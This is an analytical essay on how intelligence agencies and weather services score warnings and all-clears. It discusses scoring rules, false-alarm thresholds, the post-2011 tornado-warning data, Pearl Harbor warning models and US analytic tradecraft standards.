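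Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, observed in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government, because one can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster. More recently, in The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma*, the intelligence analyst Jacob Scheidemann called on agencies to record the attacks they prevent, partly to justify their funding.

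Grabo and Scheidemann want recognition for warnings that worked. An analyst who gives a correct all-clear has instead looked at suspicious evidence and rightly told officials that they can leave the troops in barracks. An agency that credited prevented attacks and ignored all-clears would make overwarning worse, because a warning could earn praise whether or not an attack followed. The case for crediting all-clears comes mainly from psychologists such as McClelland, Tetlock and Mellers, who want agencies to keep a running score of every judgment.

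### Why counting correct all-clears fails

The simplest scorecard would count how often each analyst was right. Suppose 1% of suspicious cases are real threats. An analyst who gives the all-clear every time, without reading anything, will be right in 990 of 1,000 cases and will miss all ten threats.

If 10 of 1,000 cases are real threats, an analyst who reads nothing and always gives the all-clear will be right in 990 cases but miss all 10 threats. A careful analyst who catches half of the threats and raises a false alarm in 2% of the harmless cases will miss five threats and raise about 20 false alarms, and so will be right in about 975 cases. If a miss harms the country nine times as much as a false alarm, the careful analyst's errors do as much harm as about 65 false alarms, while the other analyst's do as much as 90. Ranking analysts by their number of correct judgments would nevertheless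 put the one who reads nothing first.

Counting correct all-clears also rewards repetition. Davis describes how American analysts repeatedly reported, in the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, that Iraq was unlikely to go to war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and they shared this assumption so widely that they rarely examined it. Had they issued one all-clear a month, a scorekeeper would have marked eleven of the twelve correct, even though all twelve depended on the same mistaken assumption.

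### What a fixed charge for false alarms does

An agency could instead leave the blame for misses in place and balance it with a penalty for false alarms. The illustrative model of scoring and blame shows what would happen. In that model, the analyst believes a threat has probability p, reports r, and pays k times the squared error plus blame of B(1 − r) if the attack happens. Now let the agency add a charge of A·r when nothing happens, so that a louder false alarm costs more. The expected total is

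k[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] + pB(1 − r) + (1 − p)Ar,

and the report that makes it smallest is

r = p + [pB − A(1 − p)]/2k,

within the limits of 0 and 1. The term in square brackets is the distortion. It disappears only when pB = A(1 − p), which means p = A/(A + B). That is the same expression as the warning threshold, so the agency can choose the one belief that analysts will report honestly but cannot make them honest about the others.

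Suppose blame for a miss is 4 times k and the charge is 0.444 times k, which puts the honest point at 10%.

| What the analyst believes | Report with blame for misses only | Report with the charge added |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 0% |
| 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 42% |
| 30% | 90% | 74% |

The charge removes the exaggeration at 10% and reduces it above that, but it also leads the analyst to report small threats as 0%. With these figures, the reported probability is about 3.2 times as far from 10% as the analyst's actual estimate, so the analyst reports any threat below about 7% as 0% and any threat above about 38% as 100%. About two in every hundred threats that the analyst correctly estimates at 2% will lead to attacks, and officials will have been told that the chance of each was 0%.

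Giving a bonus for all-clears would have the same effect as the charge. A bonus of A(1 − r) for each quiet outcome differs from the charge only by the fixed amount A, which does not depend on the analyst's report.

A sliding charge would work better. Raising the report reduces expected blame at a rate of pB, so the charge has to rise at a rate that exactly offsets this when the report is honest. That requires a slope of Br/(1 − r), and the charge with that slope is

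B[−ln(1 − r) − r].

When no attack comes, this charge is 0.0002 of the full blame for a miss after a 2% forecast, 0.005 after a 10% forecast, 0.19 after a 50% forecast and 1.4 after a 90% forecast. No agency could apply the formula exactly, because it would have to know in advance how harshly outsiders will blame its analysts. But managers can use it as a rough guide. When an attack does not happen, they should leave analysts alone if they called it improbable and ask them hard questions if they called it nearly certain.

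### Giving more credit for harder all-clears

An all-clear is worth more when there was good reason to expect trouble. An agency can build this into the score by comparing each forecast with a base rate, b, that it fixes beforehand. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the credit is

(b − x)² − (r − x)².

Suppose a fifth of similar border crises have led to fighting, and an analyst puts the chance this time at 5%. If the crisis passes, the analyst gains 0.04 − 0.0025, or 0.0375. If fighting breaks out, the analyst loses about 0.26. For a threat with a base rate of 1%, an analyst who says 0% gains 0.0001 if nothing happens and loses 0.0199 if something does. Over a hundred such threats with one attack among them, an analyst who always says 0% has a net loss of 0.01.

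An honest analyst can expect to earn (b − p)², the squared gap between the base rate and the analyst's own probability. Repeating the base rate earns nothing. The rule remains proper, unlike a skill score, because the agency subtracts a figure it set before the event.

The agency also has to set its questions in advance and give each one a deadline. Without a deadline, no one can ever show that a warning was wrong or that an all-clear was right. Each analyst must answer every question, so that analysts can't protect themselves by staying silent and every all-clear leaves a written number that someone can score.

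A useful list would include early signs as well as attacks. During the Cold War, Grabo writes, American agencies began to compile lists of activities that might precede hostilities. An agency could turn an entry into a question, such as whether a neighbour will call up its reservists by 1 June. Call-ups are more common than invasions, so analysts would get more chances to show that they can tell a real threat from a harmless one. Davis recommends that analysts also name "signposts", early indications that their main judgment needs revising. An analyst who gave an all-clear on Iraq could have listed signs that the country was ready to fight again, and a reviewer could later have checked whether any had appeared.

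Base rates are a poor guide when an adversary does something new. Davis (2003), in a second paper on strategic warning, gives the example of the September 1962 estimate in which American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. He thinks analysts' understanding of how things usually work fails to account for such exceptional developments. Scoring would have penalised that all-clear afterwards, but the agency could not have learned from any table of earlier cases how difficult the question was.

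### Which files should reviewers open?

Scores cover only the questions on the list, so an agency would still need people to read the reasoning behind some of its judgments. Choosing the files at random avoids the one-sidedness of an inquiry held only after an attack, but if 1% of cases are real threats, a random sample of 50 files has about a 60% chance of containing none.

The agency can avoid this problem by reviewing every judgment that preceded an attack and a random sample of the rest. Suppose it made 1,000 judgments in a year, ten of which preceded attacks. Reviewers read those ten files and 50 of the other 990, so each file in the sample represents about 20 judgments. If they find that analysts missed four of the attacks and gave needless warnings in five of the sampled files, they can estimate that the agency raised about 99 false alarms that year. With a sample this small, the true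 figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 220, but an inquiry into the attacks alone would have found the four misses and none of the false alarms.

To protect analysts from outcome bias, reviewers should read each file without knowing what happened next and write down the probability they would have given. This won't work for famous attacks, since every reviewer will recognise them. For those, the agency could pair the file with one from a quiet period when the signs looked much the same, and ask reviewers why an analyst should have warned in one case and not the other. If they can't explain it, the analysts who missed the attack may have done nothing wrong.

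Agencies should hold these reviews on a fixed schedule. If an agency investigates every miss but investigates false alarms only when someone complains, analysts will learn to worry more about misses. A yearly review of misses, false alarms and quiet periods would make it hard for analysts to guess what the reviewers will criticise, which is one of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most self-critically.

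### When the warning prevents the attack

All these designs assume that an attack that did not happen was never going to happen. Scheidemann imagines officials who receive a tip that terrorists plan to attack a concert. They add guards and police, and the concert passes without incident. An agency that records this as a false alarm may be punishing an analyst for saving lives, but if it records a success, analysts can claim credit for any warning that no attack follows.

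Davis (2003) argues that warning should aim to limit damage rather than to predict accurately. He counts the American effort that defused preparations for war between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s as a success for estimative analysis. His standard suits the purpose of warning, but an agency that counted only the damage from attacks would find no fault with an analyst who warned every day, because false alarms cause no casualties. Davis recognises that precautions against one threat use up money and attention that a government may need for another, so a reviewer who applied his standard would have to count those losses too.

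A more exact remedy is to have analysts make forecasts that depend on what the government does. An analyst gives one probability that terrorists will attack a concert if officials do nothing and another if they add guards. The agency then scores only the forecast that matches what officials did. If they added guards and the concert passed quietly, an analyst who had given a high probability without guards and a low one with them would no longer appear to have been wrong.

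An analyst can exploit this arrangement. If officials add guards whenever the first number exceeds 10%, an analyst who believes the right figure is 5% can write 50%. The officials will act and nobody will score the 50%, so the analyst will face no penalty for overwarning.

To close this gap, the agency has to let a few high forecasts pass without any precaution. Where the precautions are minor, officials could act on a randomly chosen nine in ten of the warnings just above their threshold. The agency could then score the "do nothing" forecast in the remaining tenth and multiply the result by ten to make up for the missing cases. Skipping these precautions should add little expected loss, because acting and waiting have equal expected losses at the threshold. No government would do this with a plot that might kill hundreds of people, so the method can only test how honestly analysts report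 lesser threats.

Evidence of a near miss can help in serious cases. Scheidemann suggests that analysts record what an adversary does after a public warning, such as ceasing to communicate or driving a suspicious vehicle back to base. These signs are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a suspect network goes quiet after 60% of warnings about real plots that its members then call off, and after 30% of warnings about plots that never existed. By Bayes' theorem, silence then doubles the odds that there was a plot, so a 5% probability rises to about 9.5%. Arresting suspects with explosives and a map of the venue would provide much stronger evidence.

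Another of his suggestions would encourage overwarning. He proposes that agencies use the probability analysts stated before an intervention to show how much it changed the outcome. Analysts who considered an attack nearly certain would state 95% to 99%. If an agency treated a 97% forecast followed by no attack as proof of prevention, the analysts who exaggerated most would appear to have had the greatest effect. The stated probability cannot be evidence of prevention because its accuracy is in doubt. People who had no part in the warning should judge whether there was a plot, using signs that the analysts listed before officials acted.

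### What happened to tornado warnings after 2011

The US National Weather Service publishes annual figures on both kinds of error. Its detection rate measures how many tornadoes it warned of, and its false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. (The false-alarm rate in signal detection theory is instead a share of harmless situations.)

For years the service accepted many false alarms in order to catch more tornadoes. When it missed its false-alarm target in 2005, its parent agency, NOAA, explained that, with the technology of the time, better detection meant more false alarms. NOAA added that emergency managers and the media had described these as "tolerable" in return for earlier and more accurate warnings.

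Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, tracked tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it formed. By that measure, forecasters detected 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. The rate fell to 63% in 2012 and 53% in 2013, and stayed near 50% until the end of the study. The false-alarm ratio, which had been about 75%, also fell. When forecasters warned in advance, they gave an average of 15.6 minutes' notice from 2012 to 2016, down from 18.8 minutes.

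A loss of skill would normally lower detection or raise the share of false alarms. Both figures fell together, as happens when forecasters demand stronger evidence before they warn. Brooks and Correia connect the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, which devastated Joplin, Missouri. They inferred this from the pattern of warnings, not from interviews with forecasters. They also point to a drop in the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30. A shorter warning is more likely to expire before the tornado forms.

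Their best supporting evidence is that performance on severe thunderstorm warnings, which had attracted no such complaints, hardly changed in 2012. If poorer training or heavier workloads had caused the drop in tornado detection, thunderstorm warnings should have gotten worse too.

To check whether skill stayed the same, however, Brooks and Correia needed the number of correct all-clears, meaning the storms that forecasters considered and rightly left without a warning. The service's records don't include that number, so the two researchers assumed that one in ten of the situations forecasters considered produced a tornado. They thought the true share was unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%. The table below applies all three shares to rounded results of 66% detection and 75% false alarms before 2012, and 51% detection and 70% false alarms afterwards. A higher d′ means better discrimination.

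| Assumed share of situations that produce a tornado | d′ before 2012 | d′ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Under the middle assumption about how common tornadoes were among the storms considered, skill barely changed. It fell slightly if tornadoes were rarer and rose if they were more common. The threshold for warning changed much more, but nobody can rule out a small change in skill without a record of the all-clears. An intelligence agency that logged only its warnings would face the same uncertainty about its analysts.

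Later figures suggest that the higher threshold lasted. In *NWS Tornado Warnings*, a regional analysis with data to 2017, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) also found that detection and false alarms fell significantly from 2012. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) examined results up to 2022 for the government's inspectors in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. They found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the twelve years since 2011 but never met its goals for detection or advance notice in that period. They considered a higher threshold consistent with the decline but could not establish the cause.

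The current tornado-warning goals, a detection rate of at least 72% and false alarms in at most 71% of warnings, may be impossible to meet together. If one situation in ten produces a tornado, meeting both takes a skill level (d′) of about 1.4, somewhat more than forecasters have achieved. The comparison is rough because the official detection rate gives partial credit for warnings that arrive after a tornado has formed. But forecasters below that skill level can meet one goal only by missing the other, and since 2011 they have mostly met the false-alarm goal.

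Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *The Tornado Warning Mess* (2024), by a persistent critic of the service, argues that the exchange was not worthwhile. It puts the false-alarm ratio at 69.4% for 2016 to 2020 and 66% in 2022, and questions whether the public would notice so small a difference. But the ratio understates the change because forecasters were also issuing fewer warnings. If each successful warning is treated as covering one tornado, the rounded figures above imply that false alarms fell from about 198 to about 119 per 100 tornadoes. Tornadoes that formed without a warning rose from 34 to 49 per 100.

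Forecasters therefore avoided about five false alarms for each additional tornado they failed to warn of in advance. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, though Smith points out that weak tornadoes also kill people. Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated how much harm each kind of error does, so nobody could say whether forecasters had warned too often before 2012 or too rarely afterwards.

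## Who should decide how many false alarms a missed threat is worth?

Comparing the harm of a missed tornado with the harm of a false alarm is partly a value judgment, which forecasters are no more entitled than anyone else to make. Some researchers therefore want analysts to state probabilities and answer for their accuracy, while elected or appointed overseers choose the probability that triggers an alarm and answer for that choice.

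This division also lets one estimate serve people who face different costs. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, uses a standard form of the warning threshold, in which someone who can prevent a loss L by spending C should act whenever the probability of that loss exceeds C/L. A port that can prevent $50 million of storm damage by spending $1 million should act above 2%, while a concert promoter who can save $2 million for the same price should act only above 50%. A forecaster who issued only a yes-or-no warning would have to pick one threshold for both.

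### Three steps away from blame

Tetlock and Mellers based their 2011 plan for ending accountability ping-pong on this division of labour. The plan begins with private meetings in which the heads of the intelligence agencies try to persuade leaders of both parties to stop judging analysts by hindsight. They admit that some politicians may like things as they are, because intelligence is useful to them in office and easy to attack in opposition, but they reply that even those politicians have to pretend to care about the truth.

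Next, agencies would score analysts' probabilities with a rule that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, as the Brier score does. This should help when liberals suspect conservative analysts of inflating the Iraqi threat to justify a war, or when conservatives suspect liberal analysts of playing down the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes to favour negotiation. Agencies could also use the scores to check whether managers give the highest ratings for reasoning to the most accurate analysts.

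Finally, rival camps would agree in advance on tests of their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed this method, adversarial collaboration, for scientific disputes. Tetlock and Mellers apply it to China. One camp thinks China wants to expand and the United States should arm its neighbours, while the other thinks China is defensive and encircling it would provoke it. Each camp would state what evidence would lower its confidence. If the Chinese navy claimed islands more aggressively than the second camp expected, that camp might have to cut its confidence from 90% to 75%. By Bayes' theorem, this cut implies that such aggression is three times as likely if the camp is wrong as if it is right. The camps can argue about that ratio before anything happens.

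Joint tests would also help overseers separate disagreements about probability from disagreements about values. Suppose one camp puts the chance of a blockade of Taiwan at 3% and the other at 15%. Years of scored forecasts might bring the two figures closer together. Any remaining dispute about whether a 5% chance is enough to act on would be about values, and politicians could not leave it to the analysts to settle.

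Tetlock and Mellers don't expect hawks to become doves, since either side can explain away a failed prediction. They are also unsure how well the method will work outside science. They understand why no agency wants to go first, since the one that does might expose its mistakes, forecast less accurately than a prediction market and lose policymakers' attention.

### Scores that reflect what overseers value

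Overseers may care much more about misses than about false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies keep scoring analysts neutrally but also offer overseers a choice of "value-weighted" scores, which count one kind of error more heavily. They give no formula, but a simple version multiplies the squared error by ten whenever an attack happens. In the invented example below, two analysts judge the same 20 threats, two of which lead to attacks.

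| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for one attack | 60% | 30% |
| Estimate for the other attack | 2% | 30% |
| Estimate for each of five threats that came to nothing | 2% | 30% |
| Estimate for each of the other thirteen | 2% | 2% |
| Total penalty, errors weighted equally | 1.13 | 1.44 |
| Total penalty, misses weighted ten times | 11.21 | 10.26 |

The first analyst scores better when misses and false alarms count equally, because the second gave a 30% chance to five threats that never materialized. If misses count ten times as much as false alarms, the second scores better, because the first gave one of the attacks only a 2% chance.

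An agency that rewarded analysts for this weighted score would bring back overwarning. An analyst who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a penalty of

10p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = 10p/(1 + 9p). An analyst who believes 5% should therefore write 34%. The score could mislead overseers too, since an analyst who exaggerated would often outscore an honest colleague.

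Putting the weights on decisions is safer. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the warning threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The agency can treat every estimate above 9% as an alarm, then deduct ten points for a miss and one for a false alarm. The first analyst loses ten points for one miss and the second loses five for five false alarms, so the second still scores better. But an analyst who believes the probability is 5% now expects to lose 0.95 points by writing 34% and only 0.5 by writing 5%.

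Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, apply this method to weather warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. At a 20% threshold, the penalty is 0.2 points for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. Estimates of 30% and 90% get the same score at that threshold, so they add up the penalties at several thresholds. Adding them at every threshold from 0 to 100%, with equal weight, gives exactly half the Brier score. Overseers who worry about rare disasters can put more weight on the low thresholds, and analysts will still get their best expected score by reporting their honest estimate.

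### When should analysts have warned of Pearl Harbor?

Overseers also have to consider how long a response takes, because an alarm that comes too late is no better than a miss. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) presents a model that combines costs, lead time and incoming evidence, and tests it on the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

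The Americans last intercepted radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers on 26 November, and concluded that the carriers were in home waters. Using documents from the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated an 85.5% chance that the carriers' next target was Manila Bay and a 9.5% chance that it was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is. Their model divides the Pacific into triangles and calculates the probability that the carriers are in each one every half-day, assuming that they tend to move towards their target.

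Naval intelligence took the radio silence to mean that the carriers were still at home. Blum and Paté-Cornell used it as evidence of where the ships had gone. They assumed that in any half-day a working American listening station had an 80% chance of hearing nothing if the carriers were at home or in the open ocean, 50% if they were near a target, and 20% if they were near China or Japan's island bases. Each silence therefore made an attack on Manila Bay look less likely and one on distant Oahu more likely. Even so, the model's estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5% on 6 December.

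The best choice in the model is nonetheless to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unwarned attack there at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so a chance of attack of about one in 100,000 was enough to justify an alert. The date depends on their assumptions that the forces on Oahu needed two days' notice and that the loss from an alert fell slightly for each day the analyst waited.

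The same evidence would have led to different advice if the harms had been weighed differently. If an alert had been a hundredth as harmful as an unwarned attack, the threshold for issuing an alert would have been 1%. On 5 December, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was about half a percent, which would have been too low to justify an alert.

Nobody knows which figure the American chiefs would have chosen. Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the chiefs' papers for any weighing of the harm from an attack against the burden of sending the fleet to sea. They found none, so they had to supply the numbers themselves, knowing what had happened. A threshold of one in 100,000 might have kept the fleet on alert for months. Their model treats an attack as certain to come eventually, so an alert can be early but never false, which makes such alerts look better than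 they would in practice.

The exercise does show why a warning should cover more than the most likely target. The navy's actual warning of 27 November, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo, but not Hawaii. If the chiefs had written down how much damage an attack on each target would do, planners would have had a reason to include a target where an attack was unlikely but would be disastrous. But the model assumes that analysts share the decision-maker's preferences, which isn't true of those who overwarn out of fear.

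### Would politicians name a number?

Few politicians would admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. Tetlock and Mellers point out that zero tolerance for misses, taken literally, would require infinite tolerance for false alarms. They want agencies to set out the trade-offs and leave politicians to argue about them in public. A leader who wanted to act on a 1% chance could then make that case to voters, but could not press analysts to raise the estimate. Tetlock and Mellers hope politicians will be slower to attack each other's uncomfortable choices if they all have their own to defend.

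Overseers may find it easier to set thresholds for particular actions. Taggart and Wilke imagine a flood service for a river town. The residents consider failing to warn of a flooded causeway about as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 50%. They consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm if the water would close the primary school (25%) and four times as bad if it would cut off a third of the town (20%). None of these judgments requires anyone to name an acceptable number of casualties. A defence minister could likewise choose one probability for cancelling leave and a higher one for mobilising troops.

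Specialists in other fields have proposed similar arrangements. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's civil protection department asked an international commission for guidelines on using forecasts. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) supplied them in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. In *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Woo (2017) proposed comparing each precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent. For financial crises, *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) includes an explicit weight for how much a policymaker minds missing a crisis compared with raising a false alarm.

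However, overseers have their own incentives. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a correct one is spread across many people. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American agencies publicly predicted the invasion, but governments imposed the most important sanctions only after it began. If the officer is right, overseers will set thresholds too high, and splitting the work will replace overwarning with inaction. Even so, writing the threshold down lets legislators challenge it, which they can't do when frightened analysts leave their own thresholds unstated.

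### Clear alarms and unreported threats

Leaders may want a clear alarm instead of a number. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that dividing warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security. But an agency can provide a clear alarm without asking analysts to choose it. In one of Taggart and Wilke's examples, a forecaster estimates the chances that a day's rain in Sydney will exceed 100, 150 and 200 millimetres. The service uses a table it fixed beforehand to convert the three estimates into a single colour. The leader sees an orange warning, and anyone who wants the probabilities can look them up.

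Analysts would still influence alarms by choosing which threats to report. A fearful analyst could send overseers hundreds of threats, each honestly estimated at 2%, then point to whichever one came true. Giving every analyst the same fixed list of questions would limit this, but the list could leave out a threat that nobody had imagined. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model has a similar limit, because it can produce alerts only for crises that someone has already described. Rival camps could help by adding threats that the agency's own analysts dismiss. But a new danger will still reach overseers only if somebody decides to mention it, and scoring analysts on accuracy does not reward them for doing so.

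### Would a written threshold move the blame?

Suppose overseers set a threshold of 15% for acting on a warning, an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and the attack happens. The overseers may claim that they would have acted if the analyst had done a better job and said 20%. A dated record of the threshold would at least prove that they had chosen not to act at 10%, and the analyst's past accuracy scores might support the estimate. It is unclear whether an inquiry would accept this defence.

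The closest evidence comes from judges who set bail. They have a similar reason to be too cautious, because the public notices when a released defendant commits a violent crime but not when a detained one would have behaved well. Judges in Kentucky already saw an algorithm's risk scores before June 2011, when they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a fixed cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because a judge who follows a recommendation is less liable for a mistake.

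This suggests that a rule set in advance can make officials less afraid to give an all-clear. But Albright infers from judges' decisions that the rule protected them from blame, and the public may be less forgiving after a terrorist attack than after one defendant's crime. The judges also did not control the risk scores, whereas analysts produce their own estimates and could raise them to escape blame.

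Officials may also rely on a rule more when it recommends caution. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The effect faded soon afterward, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Overseers under similar scrutiny might follow a threshold when it supports an alarm but override it otherwise.

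Weather services already use written rules, but we can learn little about blame from their experience. The UK Met Office adopted tables combining likelihood and impact over a decade ago, and several other countries now use them. Taggart and Wilke report that the Met Office reviews its warnings only subjectively. They add that when a service defines its categories loosely, two forecasters who estimate the same probabilities can issue different warnings. After a disaster, an inquiry could still blame the forecaster for choosing the wrong category.

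Analysts who know the threshold could be tempted to write estimates just above it and leave the overseers to answer for the outcome. Overseers could give the threshold to an auditor and keep it from analysts, although analysts might work it out from which estimates set off alarms. Secrecy would also conflict with Taggart and Wilke's wish for forecasters to know in advance which decisions matter most, so that they can concentrate their effort on those.

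An agency that publishes its threshold can check whether analysts are inflating their estimates to exceed it. If the agency issues a warning at 10%, honest estimates should not cluster just above that figure. If analysts estimate 11% far more often than 9%, and attacks follow the 11% estimates much less than 11% of the time, the analysts are probably still inflating their estimates to protect themselves.

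## What have intelligence agencies tried, and why do few keep score?

American intelligence agencies grade reports on how well analysts reason and write, but seldom on whether their judgments prove accurate. For ten years they also ran a forecasting market that scored their own staff's predictions, but its funding ended in 2020. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have tied analysts' pay, promotion or protection from blame to their forecast scores, or to have measured whether scoring reduced false alarms.

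### The standards American analysts work under

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires agencies to evaluate their analysts' methods, including whether the analysts express uncertainty properly. The National Intelligence University traces this requirement to both a miss, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a false alarm, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, put the requirement into practice through Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the directive's standards date from 2007 and were revised in January 2015. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards of "tradecraft" (analytic method), most of which concern process. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions,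 argue logically and explain any change from earlier judgments.

Under the fourth standard, analysts should consider alternatives, particularly when an improbable event would have a large impact. This gives them a legitimate way to mention an unlikely threat without exaggerating it. But the directive lists likelihood as only one of several things they might discuss about an alternative, and its firmer rule on stating likelihoods covers only their major judgments. A nervous analyst could therefore describe a possible attack and its consequences at length without saying how likely the attack is.

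Under the eighth standard, analysts should be as accurate as their information allows. They should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, and should write clearly enough for someone to check the result. Analysts who inflate or play down a threat break this rule. But the directive does not set a penalty for a false alarm or a miss, or specify how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss.

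Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed phrases. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. These ranges are wide enough to hide some overwarning. An analyst who believes the chance of an attack is 19% exaggerates only slightly by writing "unlikely", but a reader who takes the middle of each range will understand 32.5% instead of 12.5%. Officials who want to act on any threat above 10% also can't tell from "very unlikely" whether to act, because its range includes chances above and below 10%.

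### Who grades the reports?

In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025), Kevin Riehle, a former American intelligence officer now at Brunel University, reviews how agencies judge their own work. He writes that an ODNI group grades a random sample of reports each year. Two graders separately score each report from 0 to 3 on each standard, then agree on a result, which a third grader reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency has run a similar process since about 2008, with graders from a different division than the one that wrote the report.

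A random sample of published reports includes warnings about events that never happened. But graders see only what was published, so they cannot give analysts credit for considering a threat and rightly leaving it out.

The ODNI group grades every tradecraft standard except accuracy, which it considers too difficult to determine. Accuracy is the standard an overwarning analyst most clearly breaks. Graders might notice that the evidence in a report did not support its estimate, but a well-argued exaggeration could still earn high marks.

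The Defense Intelligence Agency uses the scores to plan training and does not report them to individual analysts. This makes scoring less threatening, but an analyst under investigation after a missed attack has no record of good scores to cite. The scores therefore do little to discourage overwarning or to protect analysts who gave an honest low estimate.

It is also unclear how well the grades measure good reasoning. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale is reliable or valid, and Riehle cites van Gelder's warning that tired graders may look only for superficial signs that a report meets the standards. Marcoci and colleagues found that individual graders often disagreed, although groups of three were fairly consistent. In 2010, a senior Defense Intelligence Agency official reported that the agency's scores were steadily improving. This meant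 that its reports were closer to meeting the standards, but not necessarily that their judgments were more accurate.

### Does rigorous reasoning produce accurate forecasts?

Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate, which Riehle's review does not do. The reports came from trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces, who used public sources to answer questions about real security problems during a four-week course. The researchers kept the 105 of 248 reports that made a prediction they could check. Most of the others only described a situation.

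Two raters scored the reports on seven of the nine tradecraft standards. For the accuracy standard, they judged whether a report described the main factors that would lead to the event. The reports averaged 8.2 out of a possible 21 points. The researchers then searched news archives to see what had happened and converted the trainees' phrases into probabilities.

More rigorous reports were somewhat more accurate. The correlation between rigour and the Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts, was −0.36. Differences in rigour therefore accounted for only about an eighth of the differences in accuracy. The connection looked stronger when the researchers excluded the 50-50 forecasts and checked only whether the other 80 fell on the right side of 50%. Even then, about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigour.

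Four of the seven standards had no significant connection with the Brier score. These were describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives and showing relevance to the reader. The result for considering alternatives is discouraging because the directive includes that standard partly to prevent surprise.

The study cannot show that rigour caused the greater accuracy. More capable trainees may both reason and forecast better, in which case enforcing the standards would do little to improve accuracy. The raters also read the reports after the forecasts' deadlines had passed. If they remembered what had happened, they may have rated the reasoning behind wrong forecasts more harshly.

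The trainees erred towards overwarning. About 44% of the events they rated more than 50% likely did not happen, whereas only about 6% of those they rated less than 50% likely did. Events they gave an even chance happened 28% of the time, and events they considered unlikely also happened less often than they had estimated. The trainees could not be held responsible for a real attack, so these results support Friedman's finding that people overstate the likelihood of whatever a question mentions even when they have nothing to fear. However, the study did not separate threats from other events.

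The figures imply that about 15 of the 18 forecasts on the wrong side of 50% predicted events that never happened, and these 18 tended to come from less rigorous reports. If better reasoning does improve accuracy, it might therefore remove some false alarms, including those that analysts raise sincerely. It would do less to stop an analyst who reasons well and then inflates the estimate.

### What each kind of accountability risks

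American agencies already relied mainly on process accountability when Tetlock and Mellers wrote their 2011 chapter on structuring accountability. Tetlock and Mellers give several arguments for that choice. Analysts can't control whether a foreign leader changes his mind, and people who answer for results may all make the same forecast, reasoning that they can't all be fired. They may also manipulate the results. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services early to produce steady growth, at the company's expense. Managers of analysts could similarly reclassify errors as almost right.

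Process reviews, however, risk becoming rituals. Analysts may put effort into looking rigorous instead of understanding the world, and reviewers who share their outlook may miss their errors. Tetlock and Mellers also think that outcome accountability can protect dissenters. If an analyst gives an all-clear while everyone else is sounding the alarm, managers who disagree may criticise the analyst's methods, but a good score will partly make up for this if the threat comes to nothing.

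A simple economic model in the chapter explains why analysts might prefer to be judged on process. An analyst's results, y, depend on effort, a, and luck, e:

y = a + e.

The analyst's pay, w, is a salary, s, plus a bonus of b for each unit of results:

w = s + by.

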